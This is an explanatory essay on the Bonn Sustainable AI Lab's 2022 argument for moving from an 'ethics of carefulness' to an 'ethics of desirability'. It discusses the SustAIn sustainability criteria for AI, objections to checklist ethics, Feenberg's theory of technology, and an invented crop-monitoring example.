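# From an "ethics of carefulness" to an "ethics of desirability": the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab's argument

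## Sustainable AI and the report the paper answers

Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe (2022), in *From an Ethics of Carefulness to an Ethics of Desirability*, argued that the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly takes AI as given and tries to make it less harmful. They called this approach an ethics of carefulness. They proposed instead an ethics of desirability, which would ask which paths of AI development are worth taking and whether a particular system is justified at all. They thought a properly defined idea of sustainability could guide this ethics.

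The paper also replies to the SustAIn report, *Nachhaltigkeitskriterien für künstliche Intelligenz* (Rohde, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), which proposed 13 criteria for judging how sustainable an AI system is. The Bonn authors used the report as their example of how people currently practise AI ethics.

Larissa Bolte, Tijs Vandemeulebroucke and Aimee van Wynsberghe wrote their paper at the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab, which van Wynsberghe had founded in November 2021 to study the ethical challenges of AI, including the harm AI itself does to people and the planet. Van Wynsberghe works on the ethics of AI and robots, Vandemeulebroucke on care ethics, bioethics and the philosophy of technology, and Bolte on ethics, metaethics and the philosophy of logic. The paper came out on 8 April 2022 in a special issue of the journal *Sustainability* on the hidden costs of AI. The three guest-edited that issue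 with Jamila Nachid, and it accompanied a University of Bonn conference that they billed as the world's first on sustainable AI. Their paper addresses two topics from their own call for papers, the strength of the concept of sustainability and its normative grounding, meaning whatever gives it moral force.

### Two branches of Sustainable AI

The lab uses a distinction that van Wynsberghe drew in 2021. AI for sustainability is the use of AI to reach environmental or social goals, such as the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The sustainability of AI concerns the environmental impact of making, running and disposing of AI itself, including the electricity and carbon emissions of training a model, the mining of minerals for hardware, the water that data centres use, and electronic waste. At the time, AI for sustainability received far more attention and funding. Van Wynsberghe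 argued that AI for sustainability cannot succeed alone. An AI system that helps bring clean power to people who lack it also consumes power while its developers train and re-tune it, and an honest assessment has to include both the benefit and the power used.

Van Wynsberghe defined Sustainable AI as a movement to change the entire life cycle of AI products, from the first idea through training, re-tuning and implementation to governance, in the direction of ecological integrity and social justice. Because the definition describes a movement rather than a property of individual systems, it provides no test for sorting them. She was calling for a "third wave" of AI ethics devoted to the environment, and she denied that AI must spread into everything. In her view, society chooses where to use it, a position that returns in the 2022 paper. She proposed that public bodies weigh the carbon footprint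 of training a model against the task the model is for.

A 2020 literature review by Vinuesa and colleagues suggested that AI's environmental benefits outweighed its harms. It found that AI could help with almost all the targets under the three environmental SDGs (climate, oceans and life on land) and could hinder at most 30 per cent of them. Bolte and colleagues distrusted this result. Vinuesa's team had itself warned that published research may be biased towards positive results, and Sætra had objected in 2021 that the review counted effects without considering their scale or indirect consequences.

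### The three-pillar model

Both branches presuppose a definition of sustainability. The standard one comes from the Brundtland Commission, which in 1987 defined sustainable development as development that meets present needs and leaves later generations able to meet their own. The 1992 Rio conference stressed the ecological, social and economic sides of the idea, which the three-pillar model treats as three parts of sustainability. According to Rohde and colleagues, participants in the German debate at first treated the pillars as equals. Each had to be sustainable in itself, and the worry was that too much weight on ecology would endanger the economy.

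Climate research challenged this view. In 2009, Rockström and colleagues described nine planetary boundaries, including limits on climate change, freshwater use and biodiversity loss, beyond which environmental damage threatens the basis of human life. In 2017, Raworth added a social floor with 12 dimensions, including food, housing and political participation. On this later view, the economy exists to meet human needs within ecological limits, and economic goals do not carry the same weight as those needs and limits.

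### AI ethics guidelines in 2022

AI ethics guidelines are documents in which governments, companies or other organisations set out principles for developing and using AI. The *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, run by the German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, held 167 of them when Bolte and colleagues consulted it in March 2022. Rohde and colleagues had counted 171 in the same inventory a few months earlier. Both counts are incomplete because AlgorithmWatch last updated the inventory in April 2020. It closed the inventory to submissions in April 2024. Haas and Gießler's *In the realm of paper tigers* (2020) found that the overwhelming majority of the documents came from Europe and the United States and that only a fraction had the necessary means of enforcement.

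The guidelines resemble one another. In a 2020 review that the Bonn authors cite, Fjeld and colleagues grouped the guidelines' principles under eight themes: fairness and non-discrimination, privacy, human control of technology, transparency and explainability, accountability, professional responsibility, safety and security, and the promotion of human values. No theme is named for the environment. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 guidelines in 2019 and found that only 14 mentioned sustainability. According to Bolte and colleagues, only one of the 84 briefly prioritized environmental protection, and one other referred to AI's ecological footprint.

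The lab wanted to fill this gap, which had begun to close by the time the paper appeared. Rohde and colleagues point out that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI covers the carbon footprint of AI systems, their energy use and the extraction of raw materials. The count of 14 in 84 is based on guidelines from 2019 and earlier.

### What the SustAIn report contains

The Institute for Ecological Economy Research (IÖW) in Berlin produced the report with AlgorithmWatch and an AI laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin, on a grant from the German environment ministry. The report's imprint is dated December 2021, but the Bonn authors cite it as a 2022 publication.

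Rohde and colleagues observed that few people build AI for the sake of sustainability. In one analysis they cite, 1.3 per cent of start-ups were developing AI that related directly or indirectly to sustainability. Criteria only for AI built with that aim would miss most of the field, including finance, logistics and advertising, so the team wrote criteria for all AI systems. They defined an AI system as a machine-learning model together with the data from which it learns.

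They described their approach as an "embedded perspective", in which societies shape technology and can shape it differently, so it is not a neutral tool. The team therefore distinguished three levels at which effects arise (the AI system, its application and society as a whole) and discussed who could act on them, from developers to legislators. Their indicators nevertheless focus on the system's life cycle, where particular organisations can make specific changes.

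They understood sustainability as a process that depends on justice. This requires a just distribution between present and future generations, and it requires people to treat one another and nature justly. They then defined each pillar separately.

- Ecological sustainability means staying within planetary boundaries and using no more resources than a system can reproduce, so that future generations have the same chances of a good life.
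- Social sustainability covers basic needs, living conditions, access to infrastructure and social cohesion, with special protection for vulnerable groups. The team drew here on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, for whom people need real opportunities to lead the lives they value as well as the means of survival.
- Economic sustainability places the economy between social and ecological guard rails.

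Rohde and colleagues argued that neither ecological nor social sustainability can last without the other. They also acknowledged that dividing sustainability into three dimensions is an idealisation.

They regard developing and using AI as an economic activity, so it has to stay within the same guard rails. They therefore define AI as sustainable if its development and use respect planetary boundaries, do not worsen problematic economic dynamics and do not endanger social cohesion. These are minimum requirements, and a system can meet them without benefiting the environment or society.

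Of the 13 criteria, six are social, three are economic and four are ecological. The examples below come from the report's indicators and from the project's English summary, AlgorithmWatch's *Assessing the Sustainability of AI* (2022).

| Pillar | Criterion | Examples of what organisations should do |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Transparency and accountability | Tell people that they are dealing with AI; publish information on how the system works |
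| Social | Non-discrimination and fairness | Identify disadvantaged groups in advance; test for bias |
| Social | Technical reliability and human oversight | Check data quality; make human intervention possible |
| Social | Self-determination and data protection | Build in privacy from the start; avoid manipulative design |
| Social | Inclusive and participatory design | Involve users and affected people in the design |
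| Social | Cultural sensitivity | Bring in local experts; make the system retrainable for other settings |
| Economic | Market diversity and use of innovation potential | Open code, data pools and interfaces to others |
| Economic | Distributional effects in target markets | Make the system as accurate for marginal firms as for large ones |
| Economic | Working conditions and jobs | Assess effects on staff beforehand; improve conditions along the whole value chain, data labelling included |
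| Ecological | Energy consumption | Measure it; prefer simpler or pre-trained models |
| Ecological | CO2 and greenhouse gas emissions | Quantify direct emissions; train where and when power is clean; offset the rest |
| Ecological | Sustainability potential in application | Promote sustainable products; save resources in production |
| Ecological | Indirect resource consumption | Buy certified hardware; track recycling and reuse |

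A cross-sectional criterion covers matters that affect all three pillars: clear responsibilities, a code of conduct, stakeholder participation, documentation and risk management. The report's overview also includes a way for users to lodge complaints.

Each criterion is divided into indicators and then sub-indicators, 57 of them outside the cross-sectional group, with a note of who is responsible for each. Some sub-indicators are quantities an auditor could check, such as the share of discarded hardware, by weight, that goes to recycling, or the number of parameters in a model, which is used as one sign of its transparency. Others require judgement, such as whether people use the AI voluntarily and without pressure.

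The team also weighs uncertain evidence in its ecological criteria. It cites an estimate by Strubell and colleagues that developing a large language model can emit over 280,000 kilograms of CO2 equivalent, as much as five cars over their lifetimes, but adds that few organisations carry out such computations, and rarely. Among ordinary language models whose developers had published figures, training emitted less than an hour of 4K video streaming. Training and use emit far less than development, but they happen far more often. The team's caution about what to count has held up better than these figures, which all predate the much larger models of the following years.

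Most of the criteria came from existing debates. The team could draw on a large literature for the social criteria, and added inclusive design and cultural sensitivity themselves. They found little to build on for the economic criteria and had to develop some new ones. Bolte and colleagues say that the report does not further specify the debates and tools behind the criteria. That seems too harsh, since Rohde and colleagues cite literature under each criterion.

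The team presented the result as a first step and a starting point for discussion. They wrote that indicators simplify, and that theirs did not adequately capture the interactions between the pillars. Using little data, for example, protects privacy and saves energy, but it can conflict with the need for diverse data. The indicators were not yet ready for use, and the team planned to turn them into two self-assessment questionnaires (one for organisations that develop AI, one for those that deploy it), a guideline for development, and an instrument for assessing public policy. Early conversations with practitioners suggested that companies could perhaps state the energy use of their whole IT infrastructure, but seldom that of their AI systems. *Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI* (Rohde, Wagner and colleagues, 2023), by the same seven authors, later presented the work to English-speaking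 readers.

To the knowledge of Bolte and colleagues, the SustAIn report was the first AI ethics document in the policy field to centre on sustainability. They called it "an important step" because it went further into what a definition of sustainable AI should contain and how that definition relates to older ideas such as the three pillars. They also noticed that its criteria grouped familiar concerns of AI ethics (fairness, transparency, privacy and working conditions) with energy and waste under the heading of sustainability. If that grouping held, sustainability could become the concept that unifies AI ethics rather than one more concern within it. They did not think the report had got that far, since they still saw it as a checklist and an ethics of carefulness.

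## The objections to checklists and to an ethics of carefulness

### A pair of terms from medical ethics

Bolte and colleagues took the phrases "ethics of carefulness" and "ethics of desirability" from medical ethics, in a two-page commentary on psychiatry by video call. In that commentary, *‘Yes we hear you. Do you hear us?’*, Vandemeulebroucke, Cavolo and Gastmans (2022) replied to Frittgen and Haltaufderheide's *Journal of Medical Ethics* article on the ethics of such consultations. They called videoconferencing a *pharmakon*, a medicine with both curative and toxic elements. A video link lets treatment continue when patient and therapist cannot meet, but it also lets the patient mute the therapist or end the call at will.

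The Bonn paper quotes the commentary for both definitions. An ethics of carefulness "works from inside the technological paradigm". Its proponents accept that the technology is coming and try to make its design, development and use careful and safe. An ethics of desirability "stands outside of the technological paradigm and critically questions it" by examining the paradigm's social and political causes. In psychiatry, someone taking the first approach would ask how to keep a video session confidential, while someone taking the second might ask why a health service came to offer video sessions rather than more therapists nearby.

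For the first definition, the Bonn lab also cites *Ethical perspectives on health technology assessment* (2004), in which Ten Have asked why ethics plays so small a part in studies that evaluate medical technologies. Ten Have answered that people often regard technology as a value-neutral tool and that an engineering model dominates bioethics. Ten Have wanted ethicists to examine how people define the problem a technology is meant to solve, not just how it is used in the clinic.

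Vandemeulebroucke was meanwhile completing a larger study of the same question. *Which Framework to Use?* (Vandemeulebroucke, Denier et al., 2022) reviewed 57 articles, each with its own ethical framework for judging health technologies. In 38 of them, the motive was to give a fuller picture of a technology's risks and impacts. Only four cited a need to consider whether a technology or its funding deserved priority. These counts give the complaint about carefulness some empirical support, at least in healthcare. However, the review reaches a more balanced conclusion than the Bonn paper. It concludes that ethicists need to find a place between an "ethics of caution", which guides technologies without questioning the paradigm, and an ethics of desirability, which does the reverse.

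### Separate criteria and no rule for combining them

Bolte and colleagues found checklist ethics in almost all AI ethics guidelines. Their main example, apart from the SustAIn report, is the European Commission's expert group on AI, which started from European values, derived principles from them and ended with an assessment list. Many writers on the ethics of technology have defended this kind of procedure, including van Wynsberghe herself, whose 2013 article on the design of care robots the paper cites.

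The objection to checklists is that they divide a complicated decision into separate items, which may conflict. Rohde and colleagues later gave an example. A firm that moves its computing from its own servers to a cloud data centre will often save energy, but it may also make the cloud market more concentrated. The SustAIn report has one criterion for energy consumption and another for market diversity, but no rule for choosing between them. It also has no rule for whether a good result on one criterion can offset a bad result on another, or for how many of the 13 criteria a system must meet to count as sustainable. Two auditors could therefore agree on every item and still disagree about whether the system is sustainable. Bolte and colleagues wrote that without a unifying framework, checklists risk being "ultimately uninformative". They accepted that the report offered its criteria as a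 basis for discussion rather than a finished tool, but they thought its approach would always tend towards disconnected principles.

Medicine seems to be a counterexample, since medical ethics also works from a short list: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) explains why the list works better there. Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's interest. Private AI developers owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders and have no equivalent duty to the people their systems affect. Medicine also has a long professional history in which particular failures led to more exact obligations. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses.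 AI developers come from many disciplines and may never learn how their design choices affected people.

Mittelstadt also noted that medicine, unlike AI, has strong legal and professional accountability and proven methods for turning principles into practice, including ethics committees, licensing and codes that the profession has revised over time. AI developers must decide for themselves what "fairness" or "dignity" requires. People with different political and philosophical beliefs understand these words differently, so they can agree on a word without noticing that they disagree about what to build.

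Bolte and colleagues concluded from the first half of this comparison that AI guidelines lack a supporting goal, a professional ethos, or both. The comparison supports their diagnosis better than their remedy. As Mittelstadt says, medicine has no universally accepted hierarchy for competing norms either, and practitioners have to specify and balance its four principles in each context. Doctors still reach decisions because precedents, committees and institutional policies help them. The lack of a formula for weighing criteria is therefore not enough reason to reject a checklist. A more serious problem with the SustAIn report is that it has no procedure for settling conflicts, and an organisation could adopt one without first agreeing on a single highest value. A clearer concept of sustainability might supply the missing goal, but it would not create licensing boards or sanctions.

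### Whether nature matters for itself

The SustAIn report tried to order its criteria by placing the economy under social and ecological limits. Bolte and colleagues considered this approach viable but could not tell what its ultimate basis was. The report defines ecological sustainability as protecting humanity's present and future scope for action. On that definition, nature matters because people need it, and social sustainability comes first.

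In that case, they argued, sustainability adds little to existing frameworks. The Commission's expert group had already derived a duty of ecological responsibility from its principles of fairness and prevention of harm, and had included future generations and non-human living beings.

Other passages in the report suggest that nature matters in its own right. It defines sustainability partly as treating nature justly, and it gives the economy the task of harmonising ecological and social concerns. The Bonn group reasoned that there would be nothing to harmonise if ecological concerns were part of social ones. The group also asked whether the report favoured weak sustainability, which holds that human-made capital can replace lost nature, or strong sustainability, which holds that some parts of nature are irreplaceable.

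The argument from "harmonise" is weak. People alive today can have needs that conflict with the interests of people born later, so an economy would have something to harmonise even if only human beings counted. The phrase about justice towards nature is better evidence of ambiguity. The ambiguity changes little for most of the ecological criteria, because saving electricity or recycling hardware is good on either reading. But if a mine for battery metals threatened a species on which no human community depended, an assessor who followed the report would not know how much that loss should count. Rohde and colleagues did not settle the matter in their later paper, which describes sustainability as a goal combining ecological, social and intergenerational justice.

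### AI as a given

Bolte and colleagues also object that such lists reflect an ethics of carefulness, which presupposes that AI systems are inevitable and beyond question. Ethicists can then only set conditions for handling these systems safely, while society and the natural environment adapt to AI. Ethicists once studied only the use of technology and now also study its design and development, but Bolte and colleagues see this as a wider attempt to rein in the same unquestioned technology.

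The Bonn Sustainable AI Lab traces this attitude to the isolationist view, in which an AI system is a separate object that experts can improve without regard to its surroundings. If a system's function is fixed before anyone considers its social setting, ethical demands are imposed late and from outside. Following the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, the lab argues that developers experience these demands as costly additions that limit what they can do. Ethics then looks like an obstacle to progress, although it could help decide what counts as progress.

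The evidence for the isolationist view comes largely from Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which compared 21 major guidelines. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about 80 per cent of them, and Hagendorff noticed that engineers had, or could develop, technical fixes for the most common topics. The guidelines mostly treated technical artefacts as "isolated entities that can be optimized by experts". Hagendorff counted the AI Now Institute's three reports as exceptions because they considered AI within a network of social and ecological dependencies. Only one of the 21 guidelines, AI Now's 2018 report, discussed AI's hidden demands, such as data labelling, energy and resources.

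One reason Bolte and colleagues gave for including the SustAIn report in this criticism is that it defines sustainable AI negatively. The definition sets limits that a system must not cross but contains no larger vision of what the technology should be for. They saw the same focus on avoiding harm in Jobin and colleagues' review of 84 guidelines, where references to avoiding harm outnumber references to doing good.

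The definition alone does not commit anyone to the view that AI is inevitable, because a minimum requirement can also rule a system out altogether. The report also goes beyond avoiding harm. One of its 13 criteria concerns the sustainability benefits of an application, and its indicators include giving the system a sustainable objective. The criticism therefore applies to the definition, which requires no such benefits, but not to the criteria as a whole.

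The other ground is the report's level of analysis. Its criteria apply to particular AI systems and to the organisations that develop or use them. Bolte and colleagues conceded that this has "one clear advantage", since it identifies where someone can intervene and who is responsible for doing so. But they argued that it leaves out the wider landscape of AI. Farming and clothing production become much more problematic on a mass scale, and Bolte and colleagues expected the same of AI. They therefore argued that an assessor should ask whether a particular system is justifiable at all, given all the AI that already exists.

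They also inferred from this choice of level that the team saw technology as fixed, since a focus on single systems comes naturally to anyone who thinks that a technology has an unchangeable essence. That may be true, but people choose the same focus for other reasons. The SustAIn team did not regard technology as fixed and chose it for practical reasons. The better argument against the report is that its method misses something important, whatever the team believed.

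### The problem of scale

A focus on efficiency can miss increases in total energy use. Halving the energy a model uses per query reduces the total only if the number of queries less than doubles. Suppose a model uses 2 watt-hours of electricity per query and answers one million queries a day, for a daily total of 2 megawatt-hours. If its successor uses 1 watt-hour per query but answers five million queries a day, the daily total rises to 5 megawatt-hours.

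Economists call it a rebound effect when greater efficiency itself causes the additional use, for instance by making queries cheaper. In *Rebound effects of progress in information technology* (2006), Lorenz Hilty and colleagues noted that the energy and materials needed for a unit of computing service had fallen about a thousandfold since the first personal computers. They used rebound effects to explain why society had found it hard to turn this progress into greater sustainability. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, though AI accounts for only part of that use.

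Growth in use is a rebound only if the efficiency gain caused it. If people would have sent five million queries a day anyway, the old model would have used 10 megawatt-hours, and its efficient successor saved half of that. To tell the two cases apart, an assessor has to know why use grew, and cannot learn this by measuring the model.

Bolte and colleagues claimed that criteria for single systems inherently cannot address proportionality. This is overstated for one growing system. Rohde and colleagues list a system's CO2 footprint separately from its CO2 efficiency, and they apply the emissions criterion to both its development and its use. An auditor who measured the whole footprint would notice the increase in the example. The claim is much more convincing for many systems together. A thousand companies could each run a model with a modest footprint and receive a good assessment, while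 their combined demand required new power stations. Even an accurate total would not show whether the service was worth the electricity. None of the 67 indicators in the later framework assesses whether a task needs an AI system at all.

### What later frameworks did about the objections

That framework appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024. To develop it, Rohde and colleagues reviewed 112 academic publications and eight existing assessment tools, held two expert workshops and tested a questionnaire with four organisations that develop AI. The framework has 19 criteria and 67 indicators. The 13 earlier criteria remain, and the former cross-sectional criterion was split into six.

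The framework covers more of AI's surroundings than the 2021 report did. It describes AI systems as "socio-technical-ecological" and adds the ecological system to the levels at which effects arise. Rohde and colleagues sorted their indicators by whether organisations, developers or policymakers could act on them, and they called for regulation and mandatory reporting. Their approach therefore differs from the initiatives that worried Mittelstadt, in which companies' voluntary declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate.

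The framework made less progress on the checklist objection. It supplies no weights for its criteria, and its general aim, justice, is not specific enough to rank them. Rohde and colleagues wrote that some trade-offs may be impossible to resolve and that "societal negotiation" would have to define which criteria deserve priority. This answer is reasonable if priorities among climate, jobs and privacy are political choices, which no research team has the authority to make for everyone. But it is incomplete, because the paper does not specify who should negotiate or how a company should act in the meantime. The team's self-assessment tool, which has up to 66 questions, awards points and adds them up within ten groups. These points are in effect weights, since two answers that earn the same number count equally, but the paper contains no explanation of how the team set them.

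The three people who coined the pair of terms and wrote the telepsychiatry commentary have faced the same difficulty. They helped to produce *The Leuven Ethical Question Framework* (Vandemeulebroucke, Denier and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions for evaluating health technologies. It covers design, development and use, each in four contexts that range from the individual relationship to the whole world. It also asks about the technology's purpose and environmental effects. The framework does not weight the questions or prescribe a final judgement. Developers, patients, health workers and policymakers are meant to discuss the questions together and arrive at recommendations. The framework needs no threshold for a label because it awards none, but it leaves conflicts between values to the participants, much as Rohde and colleagues leave them to society.

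Two of the Bonn authors have since softened the contrast between carefulness and desirability. Vandemeulebroucke and Bolte (2025), in *The use of social media in social care*, reviewed 33 articles on the ethics of using social media in fields such as social work and psychotherapy. Nearly all concentrated on the relationship between professional and client, and asked how to protect privacy or obtain informed consent. Only two clearly went further, one by examining the commercialisation of care and the other by urging social workers to shape digital technology according to their own values. Vandemeulebroucke and Bolte called the dominant approach an ethics of carefulness and criticised it for neglecting organisations, society and the global effects of hardware. Yet they also called its focus "understandable and necessary", because it should lead to careful use, and they wanted further research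 to draw on both perspectives and address the tension between them.

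## What an ethics of desirability proposes

### Technology as a set of choices

Bolte and colleagues begin their alternative with a different view of technology, taken from Andrew Feenberg. Feenberg studied under Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher of the Frankfurt School of critical theory, and combines Marcuse's critique of industrial society with sociological research on how particular technologies developed.

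Feenberg argued in *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991) that people can transform technology, and that the real choice is among different possible technologies and paths of progress. He rejected two established views. According to the first, technologies are neutral tools, and a society that wants clean air or safe workplaces must give up some efficiency to get them. According to the second, which he found in Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger, technology is a cultural force that reshapes all of social life, whatever people use it for. He thought both views encouraged a "take it or leave it" attitude, in which people can limit a technology or retreat from it but cannot transform it.

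In the ethics of desirability that Bolte and colleagues propose, ethicists examine the whole chain of problems and solutions that led to a system and judge whether it is ethically tenable. This involves more than approving or rejecting products. A city council that buys a face-recognition system has accepted the vendor's idea of what safety requires, and rejecting the system still leaves the council to decide how to make its streets safer.

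Such a chain depends on what people mean by saying that a technology works. Feenberg (2015), in *Simondon e o construtivismo*, adopts the view of constructivist sociologists that words such as "works" and "efficient" express the demands and perceptions of social groups. An automated phone line may work for a company that wants fewer staff but fail for a caller who needs to speak to a person. Efficiency compares results with costs, and someone has to decide which results and costs to count. Once people agree on what to count, they can measure which design does better, so efficiency is not just a matter of opinion.

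Some people have much more say in that decision than others. Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, points out that the managers of a firm owe workers and neighbours little beyond what the law requires, so they can settle technical questions without consulting either group. He calls this freedom "operational autonomy". Managers can misuse it without bad motives, because competition pushes them towards designs that lower the firm's own costs. Engineers then learn these designs as good practice and may pass on their bias without noticing. His clearest recent example is the internet, where a few corporations gained control and built platforms around collecting personal data for advertising.

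### The energy-efficient house

Feenberg's account of how designs improve comes from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who called the process concretization. In a concrete design, one structure serves several functions. In an air-cooled engine, for instance, the engine case both contains the pistons and gets rid of their heat, so the engine needs no separate cooling system. Simondon called a design "abstract" if each function has its own structure, which makes the device more complicated and less efficient.

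Simondon usually wrote as if each technology had a single path towards greater concreteness. Feenberg disagreed and found a counterexample in Simondon's own lectures of the mid-1960s. Simondon thought that mass-market cameras were a step backwards and that the Polaroid, which combined taking a photograph with developing it, was an important advance. Instead, the single-lens reflex shaped the following decades. It let people see through the lens itself and came to suit both amateurs and professionals. Simondon had no purely technical reason to care more about developing pictures than about ease of use. Feenberg concluded that several concrete designs are usually possible, and that social conflicts help determine which ones engineers pursue.

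Bolte and colleagues illustrate the idea with his example of an energy-efficient house. In an ordinary house, walls give shelter, a boiler gives warmth and lamps give light. An architect who wants to save energy can turn the building towards the sun and use suitable glass and insulation, so that the same structure shelters the occupants and collects heat and daylight. Bolte and colleagues add that other features would have unified the design if the client had asked for the cheapest possible house.

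The example shows that a fixed goal can turn separate requirements into a single design problem. This is the authors' answer to checklist ethics, under which developers should make an AI system precise and reliable, which takes a lot of training data, but also as energy-efficient as possible. They suspect that such requirements conflict partly because developers consider them late. Feenberg gives the example of the catalytic converter, which car makers added to the exhaust to meet new pollution rules. It was expensive, and people assumed that clean air had to cost more, although the expense came from a design that had ignored the environment. A new fuel-injection system later reduced pollution and improved performance as well. But petrol cars still have catalytic converters, so better engineering eased this conflict without removing the added part. Conflicts between accuracy and energy use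 in AI may not all have a solution as neat as the house.

The house example also doesn't show how to choose the goal. Someone preferred saving energy to saving money before the architect began, and a successful design does not prove that preference right. Energy efficiency is an unusually easy goal to work with because an engineer can measure it in kilowatt-hours. Bolte and colleagues want sustainability to guide AI in the same way, and they accept that it would first have to be just as well defined and "normatively unequivocal".

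Even in architecture, a measurable goal is not enough. *From Differentiation to Concretisation* (2017), which applies Feenberg's theory to four small student building projects, argues that technical harmony between a solar house and its site does not ensure that the house runs efficiently. The occupants must also accept it as a home and be able to adapt it to their lives.

### A voice for people outside the design process

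If development is a choice among paths, it matters who helps choose. Bolte and colleagues want to give a voice to those whom AI policies usually ignore, including natural environments and the people who live with the effects of producing or disposing of AI hardware. Affected people should be able to say what they find desirable, as well as ask for less harm. Under an ethics of carefulness, residents near a lithium mine could demand cleaner water. An ethics of desirability would also let them say whether they want the mine and what kind of AI industry would justify it. The SustAIn report already asks developers to involve affected people in designing a system, but an ethics of desirability would involve them earlier, in deciding which problems AI should address.

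The paper contains no procedure for this. Feenberg uses the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, to describe how it sometimes happens. Residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, and a scientist who helped them found lead in it. In the scientist's test, lead was an element with certain chemical properties, while to the residents it was a threat to their children and a sign of racial discrimination. Feenberg thinks shared concepts like lead let the public translate a grievance into terms experts can act on, and let experts translate it into a new technical specification.

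He also admits that democratic publics sometimes decide badly, and gives the anti-vaccination movement as an example of dangerous ideas gaining ground. He observes that the public almost always intervenes after a technology's release, which is a greater difficulty for the Bonn proposal. By then, companies have built factories and trained staff, so changing direction is expensive. People near a mine may also disagree with one another, since some of them earn their living there. A river cannot state a preference, so someone has to speak for it, and people will dispute who that should be.

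### Sustainability as a property of complex systems

An ethics of desirability still needs a standard for comparing paths. Bolte and colleagues look for one in a new definition of sustainability, adapted from the ecologists Crojethovich and Rescia. The definition applies to complex systems, which consist of many elements, such as organisms and technologies, and many actors, such as people and institutions. These elements and actors interact, exchange information with one another and with their environment, and can change the system's internal structure in response. Something is sustainable to the extent that it preserves how such a system is organised and structured while leaving it able to evolve in several ways. Bolte and colleagues see a match with Feenberg, since modelling a system could show where different paths of AI development lead.

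On this definition, AI is one element of a larger ecological, social and economic system. A researcher would ask under which conditions AI maintains or disrupts the parts of that system. The research could start with one firm and extend to a country or the whole planet, and the authors expect that findings at lower levels could add up to findings at higher ones. This would address their objection that criteria for single AI systems miss the effects of AI on a mass scale.

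They also expect the three pillars to converge. In the house, glass, insulation and orientation all serve energy efficiency. Ecological, social and economic measures would likewise all serve to maintain a particular state of one system, so an assessor would no longer need three separate lists. The authors say only that this averts the checklist problem "at least conceptually", and their caution is justified. The parts of the house fit together because someone had chosen a goal for them. A region may contain a fishing community, a chemicals industry and a wetland, and if it is impossible to keep all three as they are, the conflict between pillars returns as a conflict between parts of the system.

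Given this definition, the authors call the phrase "sustainable AI system" "uninteresting at best and a misnomer at worst". If an AI system is merely an object, it cannot be sustainable in this sense. If it is a complex system, calling it sustainable means only that it can preserve its own organisation, which a system for spreading propaganda could do very well. They suggest describing individual AI systems as responsible or trustworthy instead, and asking how they help to maintain larger systems that are worth maintaining.

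Publications on AI use "sustainability" in different senses. Owe and Baum, in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 82 publications on AI and sustainability. In 66 of them, sustainability concerned the environment, but in seven it concerned the AI system itself, for example whether a health project could keep its system going. The lab does not use "sustainability of AI" in this second sense.

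### An illustration: monitoring crops

An invented case shows how the two approaches differ in practice. A company sells a service that photographs fields from drones and uses computer vision, software that interprets images, to find weeds and diseased plants. Farmers then spray only where they need to. The case is typical, since Paul Schütze's *The Problem of Sustainable AI* lists farming among the areas where proponents expect AI to cut emissions or save resources.

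| Matter | A carefulness review would ask | A desirability review would add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the software recognise diseases reliably on every crop for which the company sells it? | Who decided that faster detection was the problem to solve? Could crop rotation, hardier varieties or more farm advisers solve it? |
| Data | Did farmers agree to share their images, and does the company keep them safe? | Who profits from the combined data, and could farmers own the service together? |
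| Resources | How much energy do training and use require, and can the company recycle its drones? | Do the benefits justify another AI system, given all those already in use? What do people near the mines and waste sites want? |
| Work | Does the company pay its data labellers fairly? | Do farm workers want their jobs to change in this way? |
| Farming | Does pesticide use fall? | Does the service strengthen single-crop farming and make the alternatives harder to sustain? |

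The questions in the middle column are serious, since a farmer could lose a harvest if the software missed a disease. The two reviews also overlap. A careful reviewer who followed the SustAIn criteria would ask about market concentration as well as pesticides. The additional questions mostly concern alternatives to the service and people who will never be its customers.

The answers could change the design. If the farmers decided they wanted to depend less on chemicals and outside suppliers, developers might build a model small enough to run on a phone. This feature would let the service work without a network connection, keep the photographs on the farm and save the energy needed to send them to a data centre, much as facing the sun serves several purposes in the house. A company that wanted to sell subscriptions and collect data would have good reasons to run the model in the cloud, and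 its design could be equally well integrated.

### Which systems deserve to last

If the service cuts the costs of a large single-crop farm and keeps it in business, it has helped to sustain that farm in the sense of the Bonn definition. Whether this is good depends on whether farming of that kind should continue, which the definition does not address. Bolte and colleagues themselves call their notion of sustainability "merely descriptive", say that a normative notion must identify the systems worth maintaining, and leave that notion to later research.

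They also acknowledge that the two tasks depend on each other. Researchers cannot model everything, so they need an ethical judgement about which systems matter before they begin. But a sound ethical judgement depends on what the models show, including which states of a system are possible and which systems can survive together. A team could avoid a vicious circle by starting with provisional values, building a model and revising both, but the starting point would still matter a great deal. If the team's first model of crop monitoring ended at the edge of the farm, its results could never reveal damage to a village near a lithium mine, so nobody would see a reason to redraw the boundary. The people who draw the first boundary therefore have the kind of power that worries Feenberg.

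The Bonn Sustainable AI Lab uses the debate between weak and strong sustainability to show what a normative standard might look like. Both can be stated in terms of capital, the stock of resources a society can draw on. Weak sustainability requires only that the total of human-made capital (such as machines), human capital (such as skills) and natural capital (such as forests and soil) does not fall over time. Strong sustainability also requires that the irreplaceable part of natural capital does not fall, however much the other two kinds grow.

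In the crop case, suppose the service makes it profitable to drain a wetland for new fields. The region gains machinery and skills worth 2 million euros and loses a wetland that economists value at 1 million. A supporter of weak sustainability would accept this because the total value has risen. A supporter of strong sustainability would object if the wetland did something that nothing else could do, such as providing the last breeding ground of a species, because no gain elsewhere could make up for its loss.

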